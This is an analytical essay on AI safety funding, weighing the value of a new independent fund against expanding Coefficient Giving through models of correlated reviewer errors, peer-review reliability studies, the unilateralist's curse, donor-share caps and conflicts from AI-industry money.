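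*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two ways of organising people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead if any one of them approves it, while in a hierarchy, all of them must approve. Two independent funds form a polyarchy. A fund in which a junior and a senior grantmaker must both agree is a hierarchy.

| Arrangement | Good projects backed (of 20) | Bad projects backed (of 80) |
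|---|---|---|
| One fund | 12 | 8 |
| Two funds, either may approve | 16.8 | 15.2 |
| Two funds, both must approve | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| One fund with better screening | 15 | 4 |

The best arrangement depends on how much a good project is worth compared with the cost of a bad one. Suppose all grants are the same size and a bad project only wastes its grant. The second fund makes 12 additional grants to fund 4.8 more good projects, or 2.5 grants for each. It is worth having if a good project achieves more than 2.5 times what the same money would achieve elsewhere. Below that value, even one fund approves too freely, and requiring two approvals does better. If Berger is right to compare grantmaking to venture capital, a good project is worth far more than 2.5 times its grant, and the polyarchy is clearly the better arrangement.

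### Would better screening do more?

The second fund's staff could have worked for the first fund instead. *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the gains from more thorough evaluation against its cost. The last row of the table assumes that the added staff raise the first fund's chance of approving a good project to 0.75 and cut its chance of approving a bad one to 0.05. Two separate funds still find 1.8 more good projects than the enlarged first fund, but they make 13 more grants. A good project would have to be worth about seven times the cost of a grant for the second fund to be the better use of the staff.

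Doubling the effort might not improve accuracy that much. Suppose each reader's score is a project's true quality plus a random error that follows a bell curve. A fund that averages the scores of two equally able readers, and still approves only 5% of bad projects, would approve 70% of good ones. It would back 14 good projects and 4 bad ones, slightly fewer good ones than the table assumes. But if it lowered its bar until it backed as many bad projects as the two separate funds, it would back 18 good ones to their 16.8. Averaging does better because it takes account of how strongly each reader likes or dislikes a project, while separate funds use only each reader's yes-or-no decision.

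This calculation favours a larger existing fund if two readers in one organisation judge as independently as two organisations would. Colleagues may be less independent if they discuss every grant or write what they think their manager wants to read.

### What if both funds make the same mistakes?

Two competent funds will often agree because both recognise good projects. That agreement is harmless. The second fund's contribution shrinks when the two funds also share errors, which one can measure by the correlation ρ between their decisions on projects of the same quality. The second fund then raises a project's chance of approval by:

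(1 − ρ) × p × (1 − p)

When ρ is 0, the second fund adds 4.8 good projects and 7.2 bad ones, as in the example. When ρ is 0.5, it adds 2.4 good projects and 3.6 bad ones. When ρ is 1, both funds approve the same projects, so the second fund adds none, even though applicants fill in two forms and two sets of staff read them.

Two funds can make the same mistakes without speaking to each other. Suppose ten of the 20 good projects are types that both funds understand well, and each fund approves 90% of them. Neither fund understands the other ten, and each approves only 30% of those. Each fund still backs 12 good projects, but together they back 15, so the second adds three rather than 4.8.

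Suppose instead that the second fund has the opposite strengths, so that it approves 90% of the projects the first finds hard to judge and 30% of the rest. Together they back 18.6 good projects, including 6.6 that the first fund would have missed. That is more than the second fund would add if the two funds' errors were unrelated. A founder who wants to find what Coefficient Giving misses should look for grantmakers who know different subjects or distrust different arguments. A legally separate fund whose staff have the same training as Coefficient Giving's may add little.

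### How far do expert reviewers disagree?

Most of the measurements come from academic science. *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) comes closest to testing two funds. It studied 248 grant proposals that went through two similar review processes. The two processes agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.29, where zero means agreement no better than chance and one means perfect agreement. In the invented example, two funds with unrelated errors would have a kappa of 0.25, so the measured figure is about what independent funds would produce. But two less accurate funds that shared some errors could produce it too.

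*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) reports a better-known experiment that found even less agreement. It copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, and had 43 reviewers assess the same group of 25 applications. Neither their scores nor their written comments showed any agreement about quality. The result of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

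However, these were all fairly good applications. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the NIH had funded one batch at once and the other after revision. Leaving out weaker applications can make reviewers look much less reliable. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee used scores from three reviewers for each of 72 applications to a biomedical programme. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between applications. For a single reviewer, it was 0.37 or 0.43 across all 72, depending on the statistical method. When they kept only the top-scoring applications, their estimates were much lower and sometimes zero.

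The narrow range may be more relevant to a second fund, because hopeless proposals will fail almost anywhere and the decisions another fund might reverse are mostly about projects near the funding bar. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* cites a reanalysis of NIH grants in which review scores picked out the top 2% but barely predicted results between there and the top 20%, the range where the NIH's cutoff usually falls. Erosheva and her co-authors caution, though, that when reviewers score the whole range of applications, their scores don't show how well they could distinguish among the best ones if asked to do only that.

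*How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations* (Forscher, Cox and colleagues, 2019) used more reviewers but a similarly narrow range of proposals. In the study, 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals, so about 26 people judged each one. The average score of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, which means that the scores of two separate panels of three would have a correlation of about 0.2. A reliability of 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. Unlike a real NIH panel, the reviewers did not discuss the proposals.

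The newest and largest study gives a less extreme picture. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and used 89,284 of them in the main analysis. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, and the average of three to five reviewers' scores for an application had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. If two panels with that higher reliability each chose the best 20 of 100 applications, and their scores followed a bell curve, they would agree on about 9 to 11, so each would back roughly ten projects that the other rejected.

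Among the Norwegian reviewers, specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than the average, perhaps because they noticed more to argue about. Stable differences between reviewers, such as some being consistently harsh or generous, accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement. A fund can't expect to remove most of this inconsistency by training its staff or hiring better-qualified people, although specialists may still be right more often.

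Some evidence shows much higher agreement. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) studied a large set of proposals to a European Union research programme, where usually three experts judged each proposal. The experts' scores were close both before and after they met. The paper suggests that the high quality of the proposals may partly explain this. Scores can be close simply because nearly everyone gives high marks. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest gaps between reviewers' scores and also the lowest reliability, because its scores covered such a narrow range.

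Discussion makes members of a panel agree with each other, but it may not make them agree with other panels. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports an experiment with several panels that measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. Afterwards, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, while agreement between panels was −0.05. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that people may converge because they defer to a respected colleague, without having learned anything about the proposal.

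That is the best empirical support for starting a separate fund rather than expanding an existing one. A new evaluator who joins an existing team and discusses each application may lose much of their independent opinion. An existing fund can preserve that independence by collecting scores before any discussion, or by keeping each evaluator's ranking separate, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process does.

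Disagreement alone doesn't show that a second fund chooses well. Suppose both funds in the example approved 20% of proposals at random. The second would add 3.2 good projects and 12.8 bad ones. A new fund needs reviewers who disagree with the first fund and are still right more often than chance.

High agreement between funds on bad projects is no evidence that a second fund will add few of them. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund 81% to 82% of poorer applications, but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. This seems to imply that a second fund would add mostly good projects. Yet the two independent funds in the example also agree on 82% of bad projects, simply because each refuses 90% of them, and they still back 15.2 bad projects between them.

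AI safety grantmakers probably share more errors than these scientists did. The scientists read the same written proposal and gave their opinions separately, whereas grantmakers in a small field also know many of the applicants and often know what other grantmakers think of them. Two AI safety funds could test this directly by scoring the same hundred applications without consulting each other and publishing how often they agreed.

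### Projects that can do harm

Some AI safety projects could do real damage as well as waste their grants, for example by speeding up dangerous research or by running a campaign that turns politicians against regulation. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which any one of several well-meaning people can take an action that affects everybody. If each person acts on their own estimate of the action's value, whether it happens depends on the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest will tend to be too high. The more people can act, the more likely it is that one of them does something harmful. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

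The paper's formula is the same as the one for independent funds, but it is applied to an action that nobody should take. In the paper's example, the action has a true value of −1, and each person's estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. One person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. The paper also gives the historical example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859. Many others could have done the same, but their restraint did not help once he had acted.

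Six of the main AI safety funders take general applications. If each had a 5% chance of mistaking a particular harmful project for a good one, and they judged independently, the project would have a 26% chance of getting funded by at least one of them. Better judgement at five of the funds would not stop the sixth from funding it by mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone. They describe three ways to follow it:

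- People can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. This is the most natural remedy for funders, but it takes time, some information is confidential, and people may still disagree at the end.
- Each person can ask whether the action would still look worthwhile if everyone else had judged it to be harmful. In one version of the model, someone acting alone should proceed if the estimated value is above zero. With two people, each should require 0.54, and with four, 1.
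- Someone who still believes in the project can accept the group's decision anyway, because everyone does better if all follow that rule.

The second method needs no meeting, but everyone has to use it and guess how many others could act. It also causes funds to reject more good projects. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the curse, so it doesn't affect all collective action. It is unclear whether grantmakers allow for their own fallibility.

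The opposite mistake, refusing good projects, also does harm. In the example, a single gatekeeper refuses 8 of the 20 good projects, and a rule that two funds must both agree blocks 12.8. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. If any member of a group can veto an action, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group does too little. Coefficient Giving cannot forbid other funders to support a project, but its refusal works much like a veto when the project needs more money than they could provide.

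*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting without general consent. It notes the original paper's concession that history doesn't clearly show the principle of conformity would have done good. zachfreitasgroff (2017) raised another difficulty in his blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* If people already conform too much by instinct, that may roughly cancel the curse, and a deliberate rule of conformity would make them too cautious.

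How much the curse counts against a new fund depends on how many bad projects are dangerous. Suppose one in ten is, and funders mistake these for good projects as often as they do other bad ones. The second fund in the example then adds 4.8 good projects and 0.72 dangerous ones. Ignoring the wasted grants, each dangerous project would have to destroy as much value as 6.7 good projects create before the harm outweighed the benefit. That seems unlikely for a small research stipend, but quite possible for a large political campaign or for research that helps people build more dangerous systems. A new fund has good reason to consult the others before making a grant of either of the last two kinds.

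### How separate funds come to think alike

A fund that consults other funders may stop using its own judgement once it learns what they decided. Suppose the second fund asks each applicant why nobody else has funded the project, and backs any project that it thinks is at least 50% likely to be good. If the second fund likes a project and knows nothing else, the project is 60% likely to be good. If it also learns that the first fund read the proposal and refused, the probability falls to 40%, so the second fund refuses too. It then backs only projects that the first fund also approves.

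Given its bar, the second fund would be right to turn away a project that the first fund had examined and rejected. But if the first fund had time to read only half of the 100 proposals, 14 of the 90 it left unfunded would be good. An unfunded project that the second fund likes would then be 52.5% likely to be good and would clear the bar. Julian Hazell's account of good proposals stuck in Coefficient's queue suggests that funders often leave good proposals unexamined. A second fund that treats every unfunded applicant as a rejected one will therefore turn away projects that it should back.

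The error can also grow as it passes from fund to fund. A third fund might like the project, but it needs at least a 30% chance that the project is good, and it hears that two funds have refused. If it treats the refusals as independent judgements, it puts the chance at 23% and says no. But if the second fund merely followed the first, its refusal added no information, and the chance is still 40%. The applicant then has three refusals, although only one fund judged the project unfavourably.

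Grantmakers can avoid much of this by writing down their own score before they ask what other funders decided. They can then ask why a funder refused a project. Evidence that the team misreported its results should change another fund's assessment, but a refusal because the funder had no time to look should not. Sharing reasons also helps with the unilateralist's curse, because a specific warning about harm is far more useful than a refusal without a reason.

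Funds that never exchange verdicts can still lose their independence by relying on the same people. If one evaluator works for two funds, as at Lightcone Commons and the Transformative AI Fund, a single misjudgement can affect both funds' decisions. Two funds may also ask the same senior researcher for a reference. Grantmakers who move between funds, as Hazell did, may bring their former employer's views with them. These overlaps raise ρ, even though they don't make the funds' judgement worse.

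A shared preference for applicants with a track record has a similar effect. Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed more about the investigator than about any other part of a proposal. They suggest this is because anyone can count publications and past grants, but note that a consistent count may not be a valid measure of merit. Past grants also reflect earlier funders' decisions. An applicant whom the first fund refused has one fewer grant to list when applying to the second, and so looks weaker even if the second fund never asks about the refusal.

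## What does a new donor change that more money through an existing fund does not?

Two funds can judge projects separately and still spend the same person's money. This matters because some groups don't want to depend on one donor, and because every donor turns down some good projects for political or personal reasons. If Good Ventures doubled what it gives through Coefficient Giving, both problems would remain.

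### Why Coefficient Giving wants more donors

The field's largest funder has itself asked for company. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), the grants it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants to AI safety. It gave four reasons:

- Good Ventures declines some excellent projects, such as certain conservative groups that work on AI policy.
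- Many groups need a mix of donors, especially in policy. A right-of-centre group benefits from right-of-centre donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones.
- Coefficient and Good Ventures supply so much of the money that their blind spots become the field's gaps.
- AI safety receives too little money for the size of the risks.

Coefficient gave no calculation for its range of two to five, which appeared in an essay inviting people who give at least $250,000 a year to get in touch. Outsiders can't check the range, because only Coefficient knows which grants it offers to whom.

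Coefficient's example of a blind spot is one of its own mistakes, which makes the example more credible. Better AI systems were making technical safety research more productive, and Coefficient was slow to act on this. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for some of that research. Coefficient caught up in 2025 by expanding its technical grants. The smaller fund was useful in the meantime because it had its own grantmaker as well as its own donors. A new donor who had followed Coefficient's advice in 2024 would probably have made the same mistake.

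The shortage of money is a weaker reason to prefer new donors, since Good Ventures could also relieve it by giving more. Coefficient Giving noted that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times its estimate for AI safety in 2024. The thirteen main AI safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. If climate giving has stayed the same, the ratio has fallen to between five and eight. Neither ratio measures what another dollar would achieve in either field.

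### How one donor's dollar can release another's

Many of Coefficient Giving's leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If this limit is all that stops Coefficient from giving more, a dollar from another donor lets it add a dollar or so. Coefficient calls this an implicit match.

The size of the match depends on the limit. Let D be the dominant donor's grant, O the total from everyone else, and s the largest share of the budget that the group will accept from one donor. Then:

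D ≤ s × (D + O), and so D ≤ s/(1 − s) × O

Each outside dollar therefore lets the dominant donor give s/(1 − s) dollars more, which is $1 at a cap of 50%, $2 at two-thirds and $4 at 80%. A looser cap allows a larger match but restricts the donor less often. At 80%, Coefficient can give up to $4 million once others have given $1 million.

The match doesn't create money, because Coefficient would have spent its extra dollar on something else. Suppose a dollar achieves v times as much at the capped group as in Coefficient's next-best grant. An outside dollar achieves v directly, and moves s/(1 − s) of Coefficient's dollars from a use worth 1 to a use worth v. Its full value is:

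v + s/(1 − s) × (v − 1)

At a cap of 50%, this comes to 2v − 1. If the group is no better than Coefficient's next-best grant, v is 1 and the match adds nothing. For an outside dollar to be worth two to five times Coefficient's marginal dollar, v must be between 1.5 and 3. So the match could account for Coefficient's whole range, but only if the groups that limit its share of their funding are already much better than its marginal grants. The match is worth more if Coefficient's dollar would otherwise have gone unspent for lack of grantmakers.

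The match ends when the group has enough outside money. Suppose a group wants $4 million and caps Coefficient's share at half. If other donors give $1 million, Coefficient can give only $1 million, and the group is $2 million short. A new donor's $1 million lets Coefficient give another $1 million, which fills the gap. If a second new donor then gives $1 million, the group already has the $4 million it wants, so Coefficient cuts its own grant from $2 million to $1 million, and the second donor's money has displaced Coefficient's.

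There is also no match if Coefficient doesn't want to give the group more, or has nobody free to reconsider the grant. Some caps are only preferences, and a group that would take Coefficient's money beyond its cap to avoid firing people doesn't really have one. Coefficient has occasionally offered formal matches of one dollar for each outside dollar, so the donor didn't have to guess.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a cap on one funder's share matters. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters for its 2025 commitments: Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and an AI Safety Fund backed by an association of AI companies. FAR.AI said that having varied funders would protect its independence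 and help it withstand changes in funding, but it did not say how much each gave. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* (2025) records a grant of $6.65 million over two years, about 22% of $30 million. Coefficient may have recommended other grants. If its total share is well below half, a 50% cap has no effect, and another donor's gift to FAR.AI would not release any more money from Coefficient.

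The five supporters' money may also come from fewer than five independent sources, because Coefficient has funded the Georgetown centre too. A donor who hopes for a match should ask the group what share each supporter provides and where those supporters get their money.

### What Good Ventures leaves to others

In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. It also stopped expanding into new causes by default, so it declined to fund research on whether digital minds could deserve moral consideration. Dustin Moskovitz explained that controversial grants use up his energy, attention and political influence, which are more limited than his money.

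One reader suggested that Moskovitz endow an independent regranter and let it choose the grants. Moskovitz replied that he had once proposed the same thing, but that the public would still hold him responsible. In 2019, he and Cari Tuna had funded a group that later supported a controversial district attorney in San Francisco. Their grant was for unrelated work, and Moskovitz had not voted for the man, but local critics blamed them anyway. If he is right, no new procedure for spending his money can fully replace a new donor.

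Benjamin Todd described the resulting gaps in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (December 2024), after serving as a recommender for SFF. He guessed that groups in the affected categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's latest round, so a donor willing to support them could achieve 1.5 to 3 times as much per dollar. Todd had seen the applications that SFF could not afford, but his estimate was for one round, and he expected other donors to fill the most pressing gaps within a couple of years.

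Much of that has happened. In October 2025, Good Ventures became open to funding work on digital minds and agreed to consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups, case by case. New funds have taken up other parts of Todd's list, according to Manifund's profiles.

| Work | Problem in 2024 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Coefficient had too few staff to fund it fully | Coefficient's technical grants more than tripled in 2025 |
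| Digital minds | Good Ventures did not fund it | Good Ventures is open to it, and Macroscopic funds work on AI welfare |
| Think tanks outside the US | Many did not want to appear under American influence | Astralis funds groups in Europe and Asia, and the GTR fund is based in Berlin |
| Right-of-centre policy groups | Good Ventures had stopped funding many of them | Good Ventures considers them case by case |
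| Rationality groups such as LessWrong | Good Ventures had stopped funding them | Moskovitz gives through Lightcone Commons, but Good Ventures has announced no general return |
| High-school outreach | Good Ventures had stopped funding it | Good Ventures has announced no return |
| Political campaigns | Foundations cannot contribute to them | Unchanged |

Todd's multiple is therefore out of date for the list as a whole, though it may still hold for parts of it. Astralis now funds the Simon Institute, which Todd suggested to donors in 2024.

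Good Ventures' greater flexibility does little for a conservative group that needs to show it doesn't rely on the other side's money. Such a group needs a donor its own audience trusts. Moskovitz and Tuna are notable supporters of Democratic candidates, according to InfluenceWatch, a website with its own partisan leanings. A Republican legislator who distrusts them will distrust their money whether it comes through Coefficient or a new fund.

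Political campaigns need individual donors because foundations can't contribute to them. A donor who puts a whole fortune into a foundation gives up the option of contributing. More money for Coefficient or for a new charitable fund would not meet this need.

Public campaigning about AI may be a newer one. After disputes over its 2026 round, SFF's operating company said it did not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public debate about AI. A donor who disagrees could probably find groups with little other support. But large political campaigns are among the projects that can do the most damage, so the donor should first find out whether earlier funders lacked the money or thought the campaign harmful.

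### Can a donor be independent but share the same advisers?

A new donor doesn't have to start a fund to support work that Good Ventures refuses. Coefficient Giving usually advises outside donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money, so it can offer them grants that Good Ventures has turned down. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from outside donors across all causes, over twice as much as the year before, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). About four-fifths of the money it directed still came from Good Ventures.

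Oliver Habryka, who later launched Lightcone Commons, doubted in 2024 that this advice could be independent. He argued that outsiders would associate any Coefficient grant with Moskovitz, so the staff would keep Moskovitz's reputation in mind even when they advised another donor. He thought that if Coefficient attracted another donor with more than about $200 million, some of its staff should leave and set up a separate organisation. Habryka had a grievance, since Coefficient had cut some of its support for his organisation. But his argument doesn't require anyone to behave badly, because staff who depend on one donor for most of their grants have good reason to avoid upsetting that donor.

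Moskovitz answered that his apparent power came from the lack of other donors, not from formal control, and said he would be happy to leave the board. On his account, new donors would gradually make Coefficient more independent, which is an argument for giving through it. Both men could be right at different stages, because Habryka's worry applies much more to the first few outside donors than it would if outside donors supplied half the money.

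A 2023 attempt to separate EA Funds from Coefficient shows how many ties two funders can have. EA Funds ran the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported AI safety among other things, and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Coefficient supplied a substantial part of both funds' budgets and paid all of EA Funds' operating costs. The chairs of both funds also worked at Coefficient, and their supervisor there sat on the board of the charity that housed EA Funds.

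In August 2023, EA Funds announced that both chairs would step down and that its head, Caleb Parikh, would report to a different board member. Coefficient replaced its fixed grants with a six-month match, under which it would add $2 for each dollar from the public, up to $3.5 million per fund. It excluded very large donors because matching their gifts could have made the funds more dependent on the field's existing major donors. Parikh expected to decide some grants differently from Coefficient, though he did not plan to oppose its views on principle.

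Under a two-to-one match, the matching donor still supplies two-thirds of the money. The match did give the public more say, since each person who donated a dollar also decided where two of Coefficient's dollars went. But Claire Zabel, the Coefficient officer who had supervised the chairs, said the matching money would probably have gone to other grantmaking projects in her organisation's portfolio otherwise. Most of the match therefore moved money within the field instead of adding to it.

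The public responded well at first. EA Funds had expected about $720,000 in donations to the Long-Term Future Fund over the six months, but donors gave the $1.75 million needed to use up the match in under five months. The Infrastructure Fund had used only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million by then, and its staff expected to miss the deadline.

The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, not long after it became independent of Coefficient. It gave $5 million to $6 million a year through 2024, but the public database records only $1.2 million for 2025. Its managers partly blamed institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related projects. The fund still had about $3.7 million to distribute, so it probably did not close for lack of donors. Although it had separated from Coefficient, it was still part of another institution with its own restrictions.

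### Should AI safety groups take money from the AI industry?

The largest prospective new donors are the OpenAI Foundation and the founders and employees of Anthropic. Their gifts could free many groups from relying on Good Ventures, but would tie the groups to companies that some of them investigate or want regulated.

Funders and grantees set different limits on whose money they accept. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy. FAR.AI's policy page, *We are committed to transparency*, caps revenue from for-profit AI developers, or from charities acting on their behalf, at 10% of the organization's annual revenue. By the formula for the implicit match, each dollar from other sources lets FAR.AI accept 11 cents from AI developers.

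Coefficient's rule concerns its own investments in AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026 it said that by default it and Good Ventures will donate their shares from these investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, to keep its policy grants free of any financial interest in companies that the policies would affect. According to Manifund, Coefficient expects to have invested several hundred million dollars in such companies by the end of 2027.

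The rule removes the most direct conflict but may leave a smaller one, because Coefficient also funds the malaria charity in other ways. If the shares rise and Coefficient gives the charity less cash in response, it has more to spend elsewhere and so still gains from the rise. It could avoid this by setting its other grants to the charity without regard to the share price. The rule also doesn't cover the shares that Coefficient's donors own.

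The simplest argument for accepting industry money is that there could be a lot of it, and a group that refuses it may remain dependent on Good Ventures. Employees of AI companies also know the technology well, and many who give to safety work do so because the technology worries them. They give their own money, not their employers'. Alexander Berger made a similar point when Smith asked him about the impression that Coefficient was becoming the "Anthropic Foundation". He denied it and described the prospective Anthropic donors as a bunch of individuals. Another argument is that people who profit from a dangerous technology should pay to make it safer.

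The main objection is that these donors lose money if some of their grantees succeed. Suppose a group campaigns for a law that would reduce Anthropic's value by a tenth. If the law passes, a donor with $100 million in Anthropic shares loses $10 million. The donor may sincerely support the law anyway and never mention it to the group, but the group's director can work out the loss and may campaign for a law that would cost the donor less. This conflict weakens once a donor has sold the shares, so a former employee who has sold everything is a safer source of funding than an employee whose wealth is still in the company.

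A group can lose public trust because of who funds it, even if it ignores its donors' interests. When Redwood Research helped OpenAI analyse the Hugging Face attack, Redwood's main known supporter was Coefficient. If it had been the OpenAI Foundation, where OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the AI resilience team, readers would have had an obvious reason to doubt a finding favourable to OpenAI.

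How much a donor's independence from the AI industry matters depends on the work. Other researchers can check a mathematical proof or rerun an experiment, whoever paid for it. They can't so easily check an investigation that relied on confidential records, or learn which criticisms an advocacy group withheld. Groups that audit companies or lobby for regulation therefore have the most to gain from donors outside the industry, such as Astralis. But Astralis's refusal of industry money protects a grantee's reputation only if the grantee doesn't take such money from somebody else.

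### Do the new donors depend on the same fortunes?

A group can have many donors and still lose most of them at once. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations, because much of the expected money would come from their shares. The effect on a group's budget can be large. If n donors give equal amounts, their gifts are equally variable, and ρ is the correlation between any two donors' gifts, they provide the same stability as this number of unrelated donors:

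n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If each donor's giving typically varies by 50% from year to year, the total from ten unrelated donors varies by about 16%, while the total from ten Anthropic employees whose gifts have a correlation of 0.8 varies by about 45%. Those ten employees give about as much stability as 1.2 unrelated donors would. The 0.8 is invented, but the correlation would plausibly be close to that among people who hold most of their wealth in one company's shares.

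Capping how much of a group's budget can come from one donor can deepen its losses when Anthropic's share price falls. Suppose a group with a 50% cap gets $5 million from Coefficient and $5 million from Anthropic employees. If the shares lose half their value and the employees halve their gifts, the group must also turn down half of Coefficient's money, and its budget falls to $5 million. The group would probably abandon the cap and ask Coefficient to make up the difference, which would raise Coefficient's part of the budget to 75%. It would be safer to treat all the Anthropic shareholders as a single donor from the start and look for other donors while the share price is high.

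Money that rises with AI companies' fortunes has one advantage. Donors would have the most to give if AI became extremely powerful and profitable, when safety work might matter most, and less if the technology disappointed, when the work might be less urgent. But share prices can also fall because of a price war, a financial panic or a serious accident, and the need for safety work would then remain or grow.

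Today's main donors are less closely connected than that. Jaan Tallinn made his name with Skype, Moskovitz with Facebook, and Jan Beckers as a technology investor. A general fall in technology shares could hurt all three, but their giving doesn't depend on one AI company. Some older foundations are even less connected. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits 500 million to build a people centered future* describes a coalition formed partly so that a handful of companies don't make all the decisions about AI. But the coalition's aims are much broader than preventing catastrophes, so a group that studies how AI systems might escape human control can't count on its support.

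The overlap to watch among existing funders comes from Moskovitz's giving outside Coefficient. SFF was once a way to get money that did not come from him, but he is funding 46% of the grants recommended in its 2026 main round. A group that receives $1 million from Good Ventures through Coefficient and $1 million from SFF appears to have two equal funders, but Moskovitz and Tuna supply 73% of that money if the SFF grant has the same mix of donors as the whole round. Lightcone Commons is a third route for their money.

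These extra routes bring in different evaluators, but they don't help a group that needs to keep running if Moskovitz changes his mind, or one whose audience objects to his politics.

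## How much do experience and reputation count, and can a new fund acquire them?

A donor whose money is independent of Good Ventures still needs someone to choose the grants. Experienced grantmakers have seen how past grants turned out and know things about grantees that never become public. An established fund also receives a steady flow of proposals and has the lawyers and payment systems to fund individuals as well as charities. Some of these advantages take a new fund much longer to acquire than others.

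### What can a decade of grants teach?

While recruiting in May 2026, Muehlhauser told applicants that Coefficient Giving had made hundreds of AI grants since 2015. He wrote that its staff had spent more than a decade learning from the results of those grants and from private information that grantees share with a funder. In its letter for 2025, Coefficient Giving also credits some of the good opportunities it now sees to ten years of hiring staff and exploring causes.

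Coefficient's decade of experience belongs more to the organisation than to its current staff. Its technical team tripled in about a year, so by the end of that year at least two-thirds of its members were new. They could read old files and question colleagues who remembered past grants, which a new fund's staff cannot do, but few had seen their own grants succeed or fail. The amount of money that Muehlhauser's four early-career hires moved in their first 18 months shows that they were productive, but it doesn't show whether they chose good grants.

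Grantmakers also learn slowly from results if most of the value comes from a few great successes. For illustration, suppose 2% of a skilled grantmaker's grants become great successes, against 1% of a mediocre one's. The mediocre grantmaker would have at least as many great successes about 39% of the time after 100 grants each, and about 6% of the time after 800 each. Grantmakers learn faster from ordinary failures, such as a group that never hires the staff it promised.

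### The grant to OpenAI

The best-known test of Coefficient's judgement is its grant to OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support* records an award of $30 million in March 2017, paid at $10 million a year for three years.

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, funded OpenAI more to gain influence than to pay for research. According to *OpenAI general support* (2017), the case for the grant depended on a partnership in which Holden Karnofsky, the funder's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. The staff thought OpenAI would probably be extraordinarily important if AI powerful enough to transform society arrived within 20 years. They also disclosed that two of their technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers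 who lived in the same house as Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Critics believe Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI helped a company that made AI more dangerous. A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, who had reread messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started without the grant. The commenter thought the most likely difference was that OpenAI would have had to raise money earlier than 2019, when it created its for-profit company. Another commenter replied that even if OpenAI would have survived without the grant, the money might have helped it produce something impressive enough to persuade Microsoft to invest $1 billion.

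To explain this, the second commenter compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance of a winner each time. On those numbers, $30 million buys a 26% chance of at least one winner if OpenAI has no other money. If it already has $100 million, the grant raises its chance from 63% to 73%. If it has $1 billion, the grant adds almost nothing. OpenAI's original funders had in theory promised up to $1 billion, so the disagreement is partly about how much of that money it could have used. The grant's defender thought the money should have been available. The defender also rejected the urn comparison, having sat on the board of another AI laboratory whose investors had responded to smaller milestones.

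The benefits are just as hard to establish. The defender said Karnofsky had pressed the rest of OpenAI's leadership to think about safety and governance, but that a board member's influence is hard to prove. Karnofsky later left the board, citing a potential conflict of interest because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped launch Anthropic. Another forum user thought the 2017 decision was defensible, but that losing the board seat had destroyed the deal's value.

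One disputed grant, made two years into Coefficient's work on AI, is weak evidence about how well its staff choose grants now. It is stronger evidence that funders may learn little even from a very large grant, since well-informed people still disagree about whether this one did good or harm. Coefficient planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, but a forum user who searched for a published review found none. Ebenezer Dukakis, the reader who thought the grant looked terrible in hindsight, argued under Muehlhauser's post that Coefficient should reflect publicly on what went wrong instead of trying to recruit more talent. A published review would also let a new fund learn from another funder's mistake.

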